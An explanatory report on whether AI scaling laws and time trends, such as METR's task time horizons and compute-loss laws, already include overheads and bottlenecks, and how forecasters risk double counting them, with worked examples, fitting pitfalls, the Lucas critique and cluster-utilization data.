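# Can a scaling law that already reflects overheads and bottlenecks be used to predict faster progress?

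## What is a scaling law, and what does it mean to extrapolate one?

In artificial intelligence, a scaling law is a curve, fitted to measurements of past systems, that relates a system's performance to the amount of some input. The input is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. People also use the phrase more loosely for curves that relate performance to the calendar date. Extrapolating such a curve means extending it past the last data point to make a forecast.

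*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post from early 2026, gives a typical example of extrapolation. The best model on the relevant test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, could succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer around five hours. The task length that the best models could handle at that success rate had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and extending that trend gave somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster suspected that the recent pace was faster than the long-run one and raised the median guess to 24 hours. A month later, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already estimated at about 12 hours.

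Suppose this forecaster also knows that AI researchers are getting better tools, including AI systems that write code. Researchers were getting better tools in 2020 and 2023 too, and whatever help those tools gave contributed to the slope of the line. Drawing a steeper line to account for the same help would be double counting, which means adjusting a forecast for a factor whose effect is already in the fitted curve.

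The worry also applies to things that slow progress down. Part of every input is overhead, which doesn't contribute directly to the result, such as a day of training that engineers have to repeat after a crash. There can also be a bottleneck, an input or step that limits the result however much the others grow, such as a limited supply of chips for testing new ideas. The past trend already reflects both, so a forecaster who subtracts them from it may be counting them twice.

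### Power laws and logarithmic axes

The best-known scaling laws are power laws, which have the form y = k × x^a, where k is the constant and a is the exponent. For example, suppose a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, equals 8 × compute^(−1/2). Then every fourfold increase in compute halves the loss, so 1, 4, 16 and 64 units of compute give losses of 8, 4, 2 and 1.

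On ordinary axes these points trace a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. On logarithmic axes, equal ratios take up equal distances, so the step from 1 to 4 is as long as the step from 16 to 64. Each fourfold increase therefore moves the point the same distance to the right and the same distance down, and the points lie on a straight line. Taking logarithms of both sides of the law gives log y = log k + a × log x, the equation of a line whose slope is set by the exponent a and whose height is set by the constant k. A method that halves the constant changes the losses to 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, which moves the line down without changing its slope.

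Real exponents are much smaller than one half. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) analyzes results from OpenAI's 2020 paper on language models, where loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. At that exponent, halving the loss from 6 to 3 requires doubling compute 20 times, an increase of about a million-fold. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, which by this law lowers the loss by only about a fifth, but users noticed a large improvement both times. A straight line on logarithmic axes can therefore show severely diminishing returns in the quantity it plots, and that quantity may be a poor guide to what people care about.

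The word "law" is too strong, because scaling laws are regularities that researchers found by measuring, and nothing guarantees that they hold outside the measured range. Forethought points out that the corresponding line in the later Chinchilla paper of 2022 bends slightly, so better quality takes more compute than a strict power law would predict.

### Input laws and time trends

The curve that links loss to compute does not include the date. In this report, curves of this kind are input laws, and curves that link performance to the date are time trends. Forecasters use both, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats compute-based models and the extrapolation of empirical trends as separate methods.

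The same measure of performance can be plotted against compute or against the date. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its successive models (pretraining is the phase in which a model learns to predict text). In the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the figures barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. A flat stretch like that would be evidence that the input law had broken down if it appeared in a plot against compute. In a plot against the date, it could mean either that the law failed or that OpenAI put little more into pretraining during those years.

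One formula joins the two kinds of curve:

growth rate of performance = responsiveness to the input × growth rate of the input

In a power law, the exponent is the responsiveness of performance to compute. The law is a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each year log performance rises by the exponent times the rise in log compute. If performance is measured as one divided by the loss, so that higher is better, the exponent becomes +0.05. If compute quadruples every year, performance then grows by a factor of 4^0.05, or about 7% a year. If compute grows sixteenfold a year, which is twice the rate on a logarithmic scale, performance grows by about 15% a year. Faster compute growth therefore makes the trend over time steeper without changing the law relating performance to compute.

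The calculation so far leaves out algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that lower the compute needed for a given performance. In the made-up example, the better method reaches a loss of 4 with one unit of compute instead of four, so each unit counts as four. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain from algorithmic progress. In January 2025, Forethought cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training compute was growing fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year. Effective compute was therefore growing about twelvefold a year. Those figures are now old, but they illustrate the calculation. With the exponent of 0.05, twelvefold growth gives 13% a year instead of 7%.

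In this account, algorithmic progress changes only the constant, not the exponent, so halving the loss by adding compute still takes a million times as much of it.

### The time horizon

The time trend that matters most in current forecasts comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains how to compute it.

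The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They estimated the length of some tasks that had no usable human time. AI models then tried each task about eight times.

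For each model the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is the time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, not how long the model works. On tasks it can do, a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes several times faster than a person.

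The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. In March 2025, METR reported a doubling time of about seven months. In a later revision of the paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

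Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly shorter. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend on a larger set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
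| METR, January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The rows are not all directly comparable, because the November figure rests on new and harder tasks. It is slower than the figure for models since 2024, but that is not evidence of a slowdown. The older tasks had become too easy, and METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours on them are unreliable.

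A forecaster may be able to trust a trend's slope even when its level is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Similarly, requiring 80% success makes the horizons four to six times shorter but barely changes the doubling time, which is 204 days instead of the original 207.

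The slope is more robust than the level, but it still depends partly on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with largely the same models.

Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found public models reaching up to 27 hours. Getting from there to 167 hours takes a little over two and a half doublings, which would be complete by about September 2027 if each takes 3.6 months, or by mid-2028 if each takes seven.

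Fitting an exponential also assumes that the trend has a particular shape. METR reports that an exponential fitted the 2019 to 2025 data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). This good fit cannot rule out a ceiling, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve for that reason, and because tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

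### What "faster progress" can mean

The table starts with a model that has a time horizon of one hour and a trend in which the horizon doubles every seven months. It gives the horizon, in hours, under three assumptions, each of which people describe as faster progress.

| Months from now | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same exponential continued | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| One-off jump: horizon doubles today | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
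| Steeper slope: doubling every 3.5 months | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

Even if the same exponential continues, the gains get bigger. The horizon grows by one hour in the first seven months and by eight hours in the last seven. Someone who uses these models every day may well feel that progress is speeding up, but extending the old line already predicts these larger gains.

A one-off jump raises the line without changing its slope. Here it puts progress seven months ahead of schedule, and that lead never grows. Even very large jumps save only a modest amount of time. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of how such charts relate to real work, that a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about two years.

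The growth rate increases only if the slope gets steeper. Under the formula, that requires the input to grow faster than before or performance to respond more strongly to it.

With few data points, these cases are hard to tell apart. At month seven, the jump and the steeper slope both give a horizon of four hours. The leap from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is similarly hard to classify, especially because METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from just under three hours to just over twelve. Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt recalls reasonably compelling arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt judged that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, with a doubling time of around 135 days against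 a historical 210, but that no very large jump had occurred.

A trend that looks steeper on one measure of progress may not look steeper on another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about the pace of AI need a vertical axis on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, and that no such axis exists. For example, Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. A steady five points a year would then be linear growth on the index but exponential growth in the time horizon. The same problem affects comparisons between periods. If going from 10 hours to 20 is easier for a model than going from one to two, the measured doubling time will shorten even though research has not sped up.

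A single better tool or method may only lower the constant in an input law, which is a one-off gain. But researchers have found such gains year after year, so the slope of a time trend already includes them, and one more improvement of the usual size just continues the existing trend. To predict a steeper trend, a forecaster whose colleagues are getting new tools needs a reason to think that improvements are getting larger or arriving more often than they did while the trend was forming.

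## What happens to overheads and bottlenecks when a curve is fitted?

An overhead can show up in a fitted curve's height or in its slope, and a bottleneck may not show up at all. A made-up law makes the difference visible:

performance = (usable input)^0.5

A forecaster measures performance at inputs from 1 to 100, fits a power law and extends it to an input of 10,000. The forecaster records the total input, because nobody knows how much of it was usable. If all of it was usable, performance is 10 at an input of 100, and the power law correctly predicts a performance of 100 at an input of 10,000.

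### Waste and help in the worked case

Suppose that 30% of every input is wasted. Performance is then (0.7 × input)^0.5, or about 0.84 × input^0.5. Every point drops by about 16%, so on logarithmic axes the line moves down and keeps its slope. Extending the line to an input of 10,000 gives the correct performance, 84. A forecaster who takes another 30% off the input to account for waste counts the waste twice and gets 70.

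Waste can also grow with the input. Suppose performance is the square root of usable input, and the usable share falls as input^−0.1. The share is then 100% at an input of 1, 63% at 100 and 40% at 10,000. The fitted exponent is 0.45 instead of 0.5, and the fitted line predicts a performance of 63 at an input of 10,000. This forecast assumes the waste keeps growing at the same rate as in the sample. If engineers hold the usable share at 63% from an input of 100 onward, performance at 10,000 is 79. If the share instead falls as input^−0.2 from 100 onward, performance is 50. A forecaster who expects either change should adjust the line, but only for the difference from the sample's rate.

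A bottleneck beyond the range of the data is harder to deal with. Suppose a second input is plentiful at first but caps the gain once the main input passes 1,000. (Amdahl's law describes a similar limit in computing, where speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts take up most of the time.) Measurements at inputs from 1 to 100 are the same with or without the cap, so the fitted line still predicts a gain of 100 at an input of 10,000. The actual gain is about 32, the square root of 1,000. The forecaster has to subtract this bottleneck separately because the fitted line doesn't reflect it.

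Factors that help work the same way in the opposite direction.

| Factor | Line fitted from 1 to 100 | Forecast at 10,000 | True value at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | input^0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 30% of the input always wasted | 0.84 × input^0.5 | 84 | 84 |
| Usable share falls as input^−0.1 | input^0.45 | 63 | 63, or 79 if the fall stops at 100 |
| Second input caps the gain at 1,000 | input^0.5 | 100 | 32 |
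| A tool makes each unit count as 1.3 | 1.14 × input^0.5 | 114 | 114 |
| Help grows as input^0.1 | input^0.55 | 158 | 158, or 126 if the growth stops at 100 |
| A tool that arrives at 1,000 makes each unit count as four | input^0.5 | 100 | 200 |

Before adjusting a forecast for some factor, a forecaster should ask whether the factor was present in the sample, whether it was constant or changing, and whether it will continue in the same way. A factor that was present and will continue as before needs no adjustment. If the factor was absent, the forecaster has to add its whole effect. If it was present but is about to change, the forecaster should adjust only for the change. For example, if engineers cut the constant waste from 30% to 10%, performance ends up 13% above the old line, and the slope stays the same.

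"Constant" here has to mean a constant share of the input. A constant amount of waste distorts the slope, because it removes a large share of small inputs and a negligible share of large ones. Suppose performance is the square root of the usable input, and half a unit is always lost. Performance is then 0.71 at an input of 1 and 9.97 at 100. A power law fitted to those two points has an exponent of 0.57 and predicts 141 at an input of 10,000, but the true value is about 100. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same effect for model size, where the fitted exponent comes out too high if every parameter count includes a fixed surplus.

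### Do real changes move the height or the slope?

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) makes a serious case that most changes to language models move only the height of the curve. It argues that the exponents of pretraining laws come from generic features of today's models, such as the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, so the details of the data and the architecture change only the constants. Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at their theoretical values, fitted only the constants, and got good agreement with the losses of several published model families. They present their explanation as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

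Some experiments are evidence against this. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), making a model deeper partway through training gave an advantage that rose from 1.09 to 1.16 times, which means the exponent improved. Other changes in the same experiments, such as making models deeper relative to their width, affected only the constant.

The gain from an improvement can also shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. The best ones were 1.4 times as fast as the standard one on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A forecaster who measured the gain on the small models and treated it as constant would overestimate it for larger models.

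Forecasts of overall algorithmic progress depend on whether the benefit of better methods grows with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress by assuming that better methods shift the line between capability and the logarithm of compute without changing its slope. If they make the line steeper instead, the same methods help more when more compute is available. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that if most efficiency gains depend on scale in this way, limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress too. The data used to fit the curve would already include growing gains from better methods, but those gains would then grow more slowly.

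### Breaks beyond the data

A real curve can change slope, as the capped one does. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for such curves, borrowing a form that astrophysicists already used. With one break it is:

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

Here y is usually an error rate or a loss, x is the input, and a is the level y cannot fall below. The break is at x = d. When x is far below d, the long bracket is close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent −c₀. When x is far above d, the bracket acts as a second power law and the exponent becomes −(c₀ + c₁). f sets how gradual the change is. Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four older ones on a set of benchmark tasks, fitting each to the smaller inputs and checking it on larger ones. Their formula extrapolated best on 69% of the image tasks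 and 75% of the language tasks.

The formula did not predict a sharp break from data that stopped short of it. When small models were trained to add four-digit numbers, their error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples, but extrapolating the curve required some runs with at least 720. Even a simulation of the curve without noise, equivalent to averaging over infinitely many runs, required points from at least 415. More measurements below the break would therefore not have removed the need for data that reached it.

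A gradual break gives more warning. If the cap in the worked case sets in smoothly (f = 1), performance at an input of 100 is already about 5% below the straight line. The local slope there has fallen to 0.45, the same as when waste grows steadily. Someone who looked only at the points near 100 could confuse the two cases, although at an input of 10,000 performance is 30 with the cap and 63 with steadily growing waste. Over the whole range from 1 to 100, only the capped curve bends. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends inspecting the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted curve. If they form a pattern rather than noise, the formula may be missing a change of regime.

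Often the data used for fitting are not enough to determine whether a curve levels off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) plots test scores against the compute used in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A straight line and a curve that levels off both fitted well over the range used for fitting. Later measurements showed which one extrapolated better, but the result varied with the training run and the benchmark.

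*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer formula that handles several inputs at once and has a separate term for the limit each one imposes. This lets a forecaster include a bottleneck explicitly, but estimating its size still requires runs in which the limiting input was scarce enough to affect the results.

### How much the fitting choices matter

So far the forecaster has recovered the line exactly, but in practice the exponent also depends on how people collect the data and fit the curve. For example, OpenAI's 2020 paper concluded that training data should grow more slowly than model size, while the Chinchilla paper concluded that the two should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced much of the difference to details such as the schedule for the learning rate (the size of each training step) and which parameters each paper counted.

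Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 28 described how they fitted their curves. They also refitted three datasets, changing one choice at a time. Leaving out the largest models greatly changed the predicted best ratio of data to model size. On one dataset, excluding the parameters that represent the vocabulary from the count gave laws that diverged more as scale increased. The starting values of the fitting routine also affected the results. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a law can safely cover.

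The accuracy of a prediction also depends on the formula fitted. *Skaling* (2026) tested how well several formulas predicted the most expensive training runs in a dataset from the cheaper ones. A new formula had an average error of 0.6%, about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's.

Even when the data and the formula are fixed, many different curves may fit almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) built an artificial dataset and found two curves within 1% of the best possible fit. At 300 times the range of the data, the curves differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. On four real datasets, they searched for curves that fitted at least as well as the standard routine's curve, and these differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread exists because the standard routine often misses the best fit, so better fitting would narrow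 it.

A constant waste of 30% raises the compute needed for a given result by a factor of only 1.4. Over a long extrapolation, counting such an overhead twice may therefore be a small error compared with the uncertainty in the fitted line. Short extrapolations are much safer. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), laws fitted to small models held for one further order of magnitude, but beyond that, small sampling errors grew into large disagreements.

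### The Lucas critique

Economists faced the general form of this problem in the 1970s. Their models included the Phillips curve, a fitted relation in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment. Many took it to mean that a government could raise employment by accepting more inflation. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such a relation would change once the government tried to use it, an argument now called the Lucas critique.

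Lucas used a model in which sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises, they cannot tell whether demand for their product has grown or all prices have gone up, so they produce somewhat more. Only unexpected inflation has this effect:

output above trend = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose k is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. A year with 4% inflation then brings 1% of extra output. As long as average inflation stays near 2%, an economist who plots output against inflation finds a stable upward-sloping line. If the government then aims for 4% every year, people come to expect 4% and the extra output disappears, though the old line still predicts 1% a year. The line's height always depended on expected inflation, but nobody could see this while expectations stayed constant. The slope can also change. If the general price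 level becomes more erratic, sellers attribute more of any price rise to inflation and respond less, so k falls.

The errors can be large. Earlier estimates of how much a tax credit would raise investment treated the credit as permanent, but firms that expect a credit to end soon have a reason to rush their purchases. Lucas roughly calculated that a credit typically off for five years and on for one would raise investment by about 4.5 times as much as those estimates implied.

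Lucas accepted that fitted models forecast well over short periods, partly because forecasters kept correcting the height of their lines to match recent errors. He objected to using them to predict what would happen under a different policy. Good short-term forecasts were no evidence that they could do that. He suggested estimating how people's behaviour depends on the policy. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites a later argument that the fitted relations remain usable when a policy change is so modest that the public would take a long time to notice it.

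The critique applies more strongly to time trends in AI than to input laws. A model's loss at a given amount of compute does not depend on what anyone expects, whereas the pace of progress depends on decisions such as how much companies spend on chips and how many researchers they assign to making training more efficient. If chips became scarce, companies might well move more people to that work. A forecaster who assumes that compute will grow more slowly but everything else will continue on its old trend would then be making the same mistake as the government that relied on the Phillips curve.

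## Does the law linking compute to model quality include the cost of running large clusters?

Companies train large models on clusters of thousands of chips joined by a network. The chips sit idle much of the time, until data arrives, other chips finish or the run restarts after a crash. Whether a forecaster should subtract this idle time depends on what "compute" means in the law that links it to loss.

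### Deriving the compute law

The usual starting point is a formula for a model's loss after pretraining:

L(N, D) = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate all five constants by fitting the formula to training runs.

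Training compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to change the parameters.

With C fixed, a bigger model leaves less compute for data. Raising N by 1% means cutting D by about 1%, which shrinks the second term by α percent and increases the third by β percent. At the best split these two effects cancel:

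α × A × N^(−α) = β × B × D^(−β)

As compute grows, N^α must therefore stay proportional to D^β. Combining this with C ≈ 6ND gives the best model size and the best amount of data:

N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and D grows as C^(α/(α+β))

Putting these back into the first formula makes both shrinking terms fall at the same rate, so they merge into one:

L = E + K × C^(−κ), where κ = αβ/(α+β)

K is a constant that combines the others. In the 2022 Chinchilla paper, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28, which makes κ about 0.15. Each doubling of compute then removes about 10% of the loss above the floor. The exponent of 0.05 from OpenAI's 2020 paper is smaller partly because that law has no floor and describes the whole loss, including the part that compute can't remove.

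### What the compute variable counts

C depends only on the size of the model and the amount of data. The derivation does not include chips, electricity or time, so two runs that train the same size of model on the same amount of data have the same C, even if one keeps its chips busy and the other leaves them idle half the time.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, builds an argument on this point. Lu calls C "logical compute", the arithmetic that the model itself requires, and puts everything physical into a separate equation:

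power × time = logical compute / efficiency

Efficiency here means useful operations per joule. Lu splits it into factors for the chips, the number format, the model's architecture and the wider system, which covers cluster overhead such as communication between chips. If engineers halve this overhead, they reach the same loss with less energy, but the law itself doesn't change.

Under Lu's formula, progress over time depends heavily on whether efficiency improves. With constant power and an exponent of 0.063, ten more years of computing reduce the loss above the floor by 14% if efficiency never improves, and by 31% if it doubles every 16 months, a pace that researchers once measured for image-recognition algorithms.

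Lu's paper is an interpretation and contains no new experiments, but Meta's work on Llama 3 supports it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta fitted its scaling laws to small runs of at most 10^22 operations and extended them to the 3.8 × 10^25 operations planned for the largest model. The forecast for one science benchmark, which also drew on the older Llama 2 models, only slightly underestimated the final score. The final run used up to 16,384 chips and was interrupted hundreds of times, yet the forecast was close without a term for cluster size or interruptions.

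People count a model's arithmetic in different ways. Many current models are sparse, which means that they use only some of their parameters on each token. Reflection's open model Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses 23 billion per token, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts only those in use. Lu would count the work of an equivalent dense model and treat sparsity as a gain in efficiency. Either convention works if the forecaster keeps to it. But if a law is fitted to sparse models and counts only the parameters in use, it already includes the benefit of sparsity, so adding a separate efficiency gain for sparsity would count that benefit twice.

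### Inefficient training can change the exponent

The law doesn't include the overhead of running large clusters, but it can reflect inefficiencies in how the experimenters trained their models. The best-known example is the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 papers.

In the 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.73. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times the data. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents close to 0.5 for both model size and data, which works out to about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed DeepMind's earlier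 Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens and used about as much compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller steps, but Kaplan's team judged short runs by losses measured partway through a schedule meant for longer ones, before the steps had fully shrunk. This makes a small amount of data look less useful than it is.

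Tomer Porian and colleagues later found other causes in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced the Kaplan result and then corrected its three flaws one by one. Kaplan's team had left out the computation in the model's last layer, which is a large share of the total in a small model. They had also used a warm-up period (the early part of training, when the learning rate is gradually raised) that was too long for small models, and had not adjusted the optimizer's settings to the size of the model. With all three corrected, the result agreed closely with Hoffmann's law. The careful reduction of the learning rate that Hoffmann's team had emphasized was not essential.

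Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), traced much of the gap to Kaplan leaving vocabulary parameters out of the count while studying small models. This makes model size seem to grow faster than it does, because the vocabulary takes up a larger share of a small model's parameters. Suppose a small model has 10 million parameters, including 5 million for the vocabulary, and a large model has 1 billion, including 50 million for the vocabulary. The large model is 100 times as big, but it appears 190 times as big when the vocabulary is left out.

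The warm-up was a fixed overhead like the one in the earlier example, so it changed the exponent as well as the constant. Anyone who extended Kaplan's law to larger budgets was relying on a pattern that came partly from the experimental setup.

### Utilization

The standard measure of how well a cluster uses its chips is model FLOPs utilization, or MFU (FLOPs are arithmetic operations):

MFU = the model's operations per second / the chips' maximum operations per second

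The numerator of utilization counts only the model's own arithmetic, not the extra work chips do, such as recalculating intermediate results to save memory. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which describes a simulator of training systems, gives a utilization for Google's 2022 model PaLM of 57.8% with this extra work included and 46.2% without it.

Llama 3 had a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and each of its chips had a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. At 43% utilization (MFU), the run needs 24.5 million chip-hours, or 62 days on 16,384 chips. At 38%, it needs 27.8 million chip-hours, or 71 days. The second run costs 13% more, but the law predicts the same loss for both because C, the number of operations, is the same.

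The real run used more chip-hours than either, about 30.8 million according to Lu (2025) in *The Race to Efficiency*, which implies an overall utilization of about 34%. Time lost to interruptions may explain part of the difference, since MFU measured while training is running excludes that time.

### How much larger clusters waste

Chips that train one model together have to exchange results at every step. On a small cluster, most of this exchange happens while the chips are still calculating, so it adds little time. As the cluster grows, the exchange takes longer, and eventually the chips have to wait for it.

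*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) measured how efficiency changes with cluster size when training a model with 7 billion parameters. When the researchers gave each chip the same amount of work and increased the number of chips from 128 to 2,048, each chip's output fell by 37%, so 16 times as many chips did only about 10 times as much work. Power use per chip fell by 6%, because waiting chips draw nearly as much power as busy ones. When the researchers instead kept the total work fixed and increased the number of chips from 16 to 256, MFU dropped from 40% to less than 15%.

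Llama 3 lost much less. Its MFU was 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384. Meta also reports 38%, but that comes from a later stage with much longer texts on the same 16,384 chips, so it is not evidence about cluster size. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) also reports a fairly mild loss, with a 70-billion-parameter model keeping about 80% of the ideal speed when its developers scaled up from 32 to 4,096 chips.

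The table converts these results to a common scale by assuming that output per chip falls as a power of the number of chips.

| Model | Chips | Output per chip, compared with the smaller cluster | Gain in total output from ten times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters (2024) | 128 to 2,048 | 63% | 6.8 times |
| Llama 3, 405 billion (2024) | 8,192 to 16,384 | 95% | 8.5 times |
| Apertus, 70 billion (2026) | 32 to 4,096 | 80% | 9.0 times |

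The rows differ in model, hardware and tuning, and the Llama 3 figure is based on a single doubling. Still, they show that the efficiency lost at scale depends heavily on engineering, and engineers keep reducing that loss. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes new communication software that made Meta's Llama 4 training steps up to 12% faster and start-up on 96,000 chips up to 11 times faster.

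Most of the gap between peak and actual speed has little to do with cluster size. *MLSYSIM* models Llama 3's utilization as 42% before scaling costs, multiplied by a scaling efficiency of 93%, which gives 39%. By that estimate, the large cluster accounts for three of the 61 percentage points lost.

Faster chips can lower utilization. Fernandez and colleagues found an MFU of 60% on Nvidia's A100 chips and 41% on the newer H100, because calculation had sped up more than communication. Beam's developers report a steady 21% on 6,144 chips of an even newer type, but this figure comes from a sparse model on a single cluster size, so it can't show how cluster growth affects utilization.

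Beam also shows how much waste MFU can miss. During the 22-day run, training restarted after interruptions 103 times, typically losing about an hour each time. MFU averaged 18%, including the slow periods after restarts. Only 77% of the total time went into steps that contributed to the final model, although the company used the cluster for other purposes during part of the rest. Multiplying the two figures gives about 14% of peak. An estimate based only on the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the run would therefore have overstated the compute by a factor of seven. After a set of fixes, the productive share of the time rose to 92% for the last fifth of the steps.

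### The limit from moving data

These losses could become much larger as training runs grow. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph modelled how far companies can scale a three-month training run, and Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains their results. They found that utilization starts to fall substantially past about 2 × 10^28 operations, and that at about 2 × 10^31 a run reaches a "latency wall" that adding chips can't overcome.

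Utilization falls because the work is split into ever smaller pieces. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but requires moving only about 3d² numbers. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. If the pieces get small enough, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic.

The latency wall comes from the time that even the shortest message takes. Training steps must run in order, and each needs at least four rounds of messages per layer of the model. With 120 layers and 9 microseconds per message, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so at most about 1.8 billion steps fit in three months. If each step processes 4 million tokens, the model can be trained on about 7 × 10^15 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of nearly 400 trillion parameters, which takes roughly 2 × 10^31 operations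 to train.

Both limits depend on the assumptions. In this calculation, a six-month run could have twice the tokens and twice the parameters, which raises the wall fourfold. If companies can increase the number of tokens processed per step as quickly as one 2024 study suggests, utilization starts to fall at about 3 × 10^30 operations instead of 2 × 10^28.

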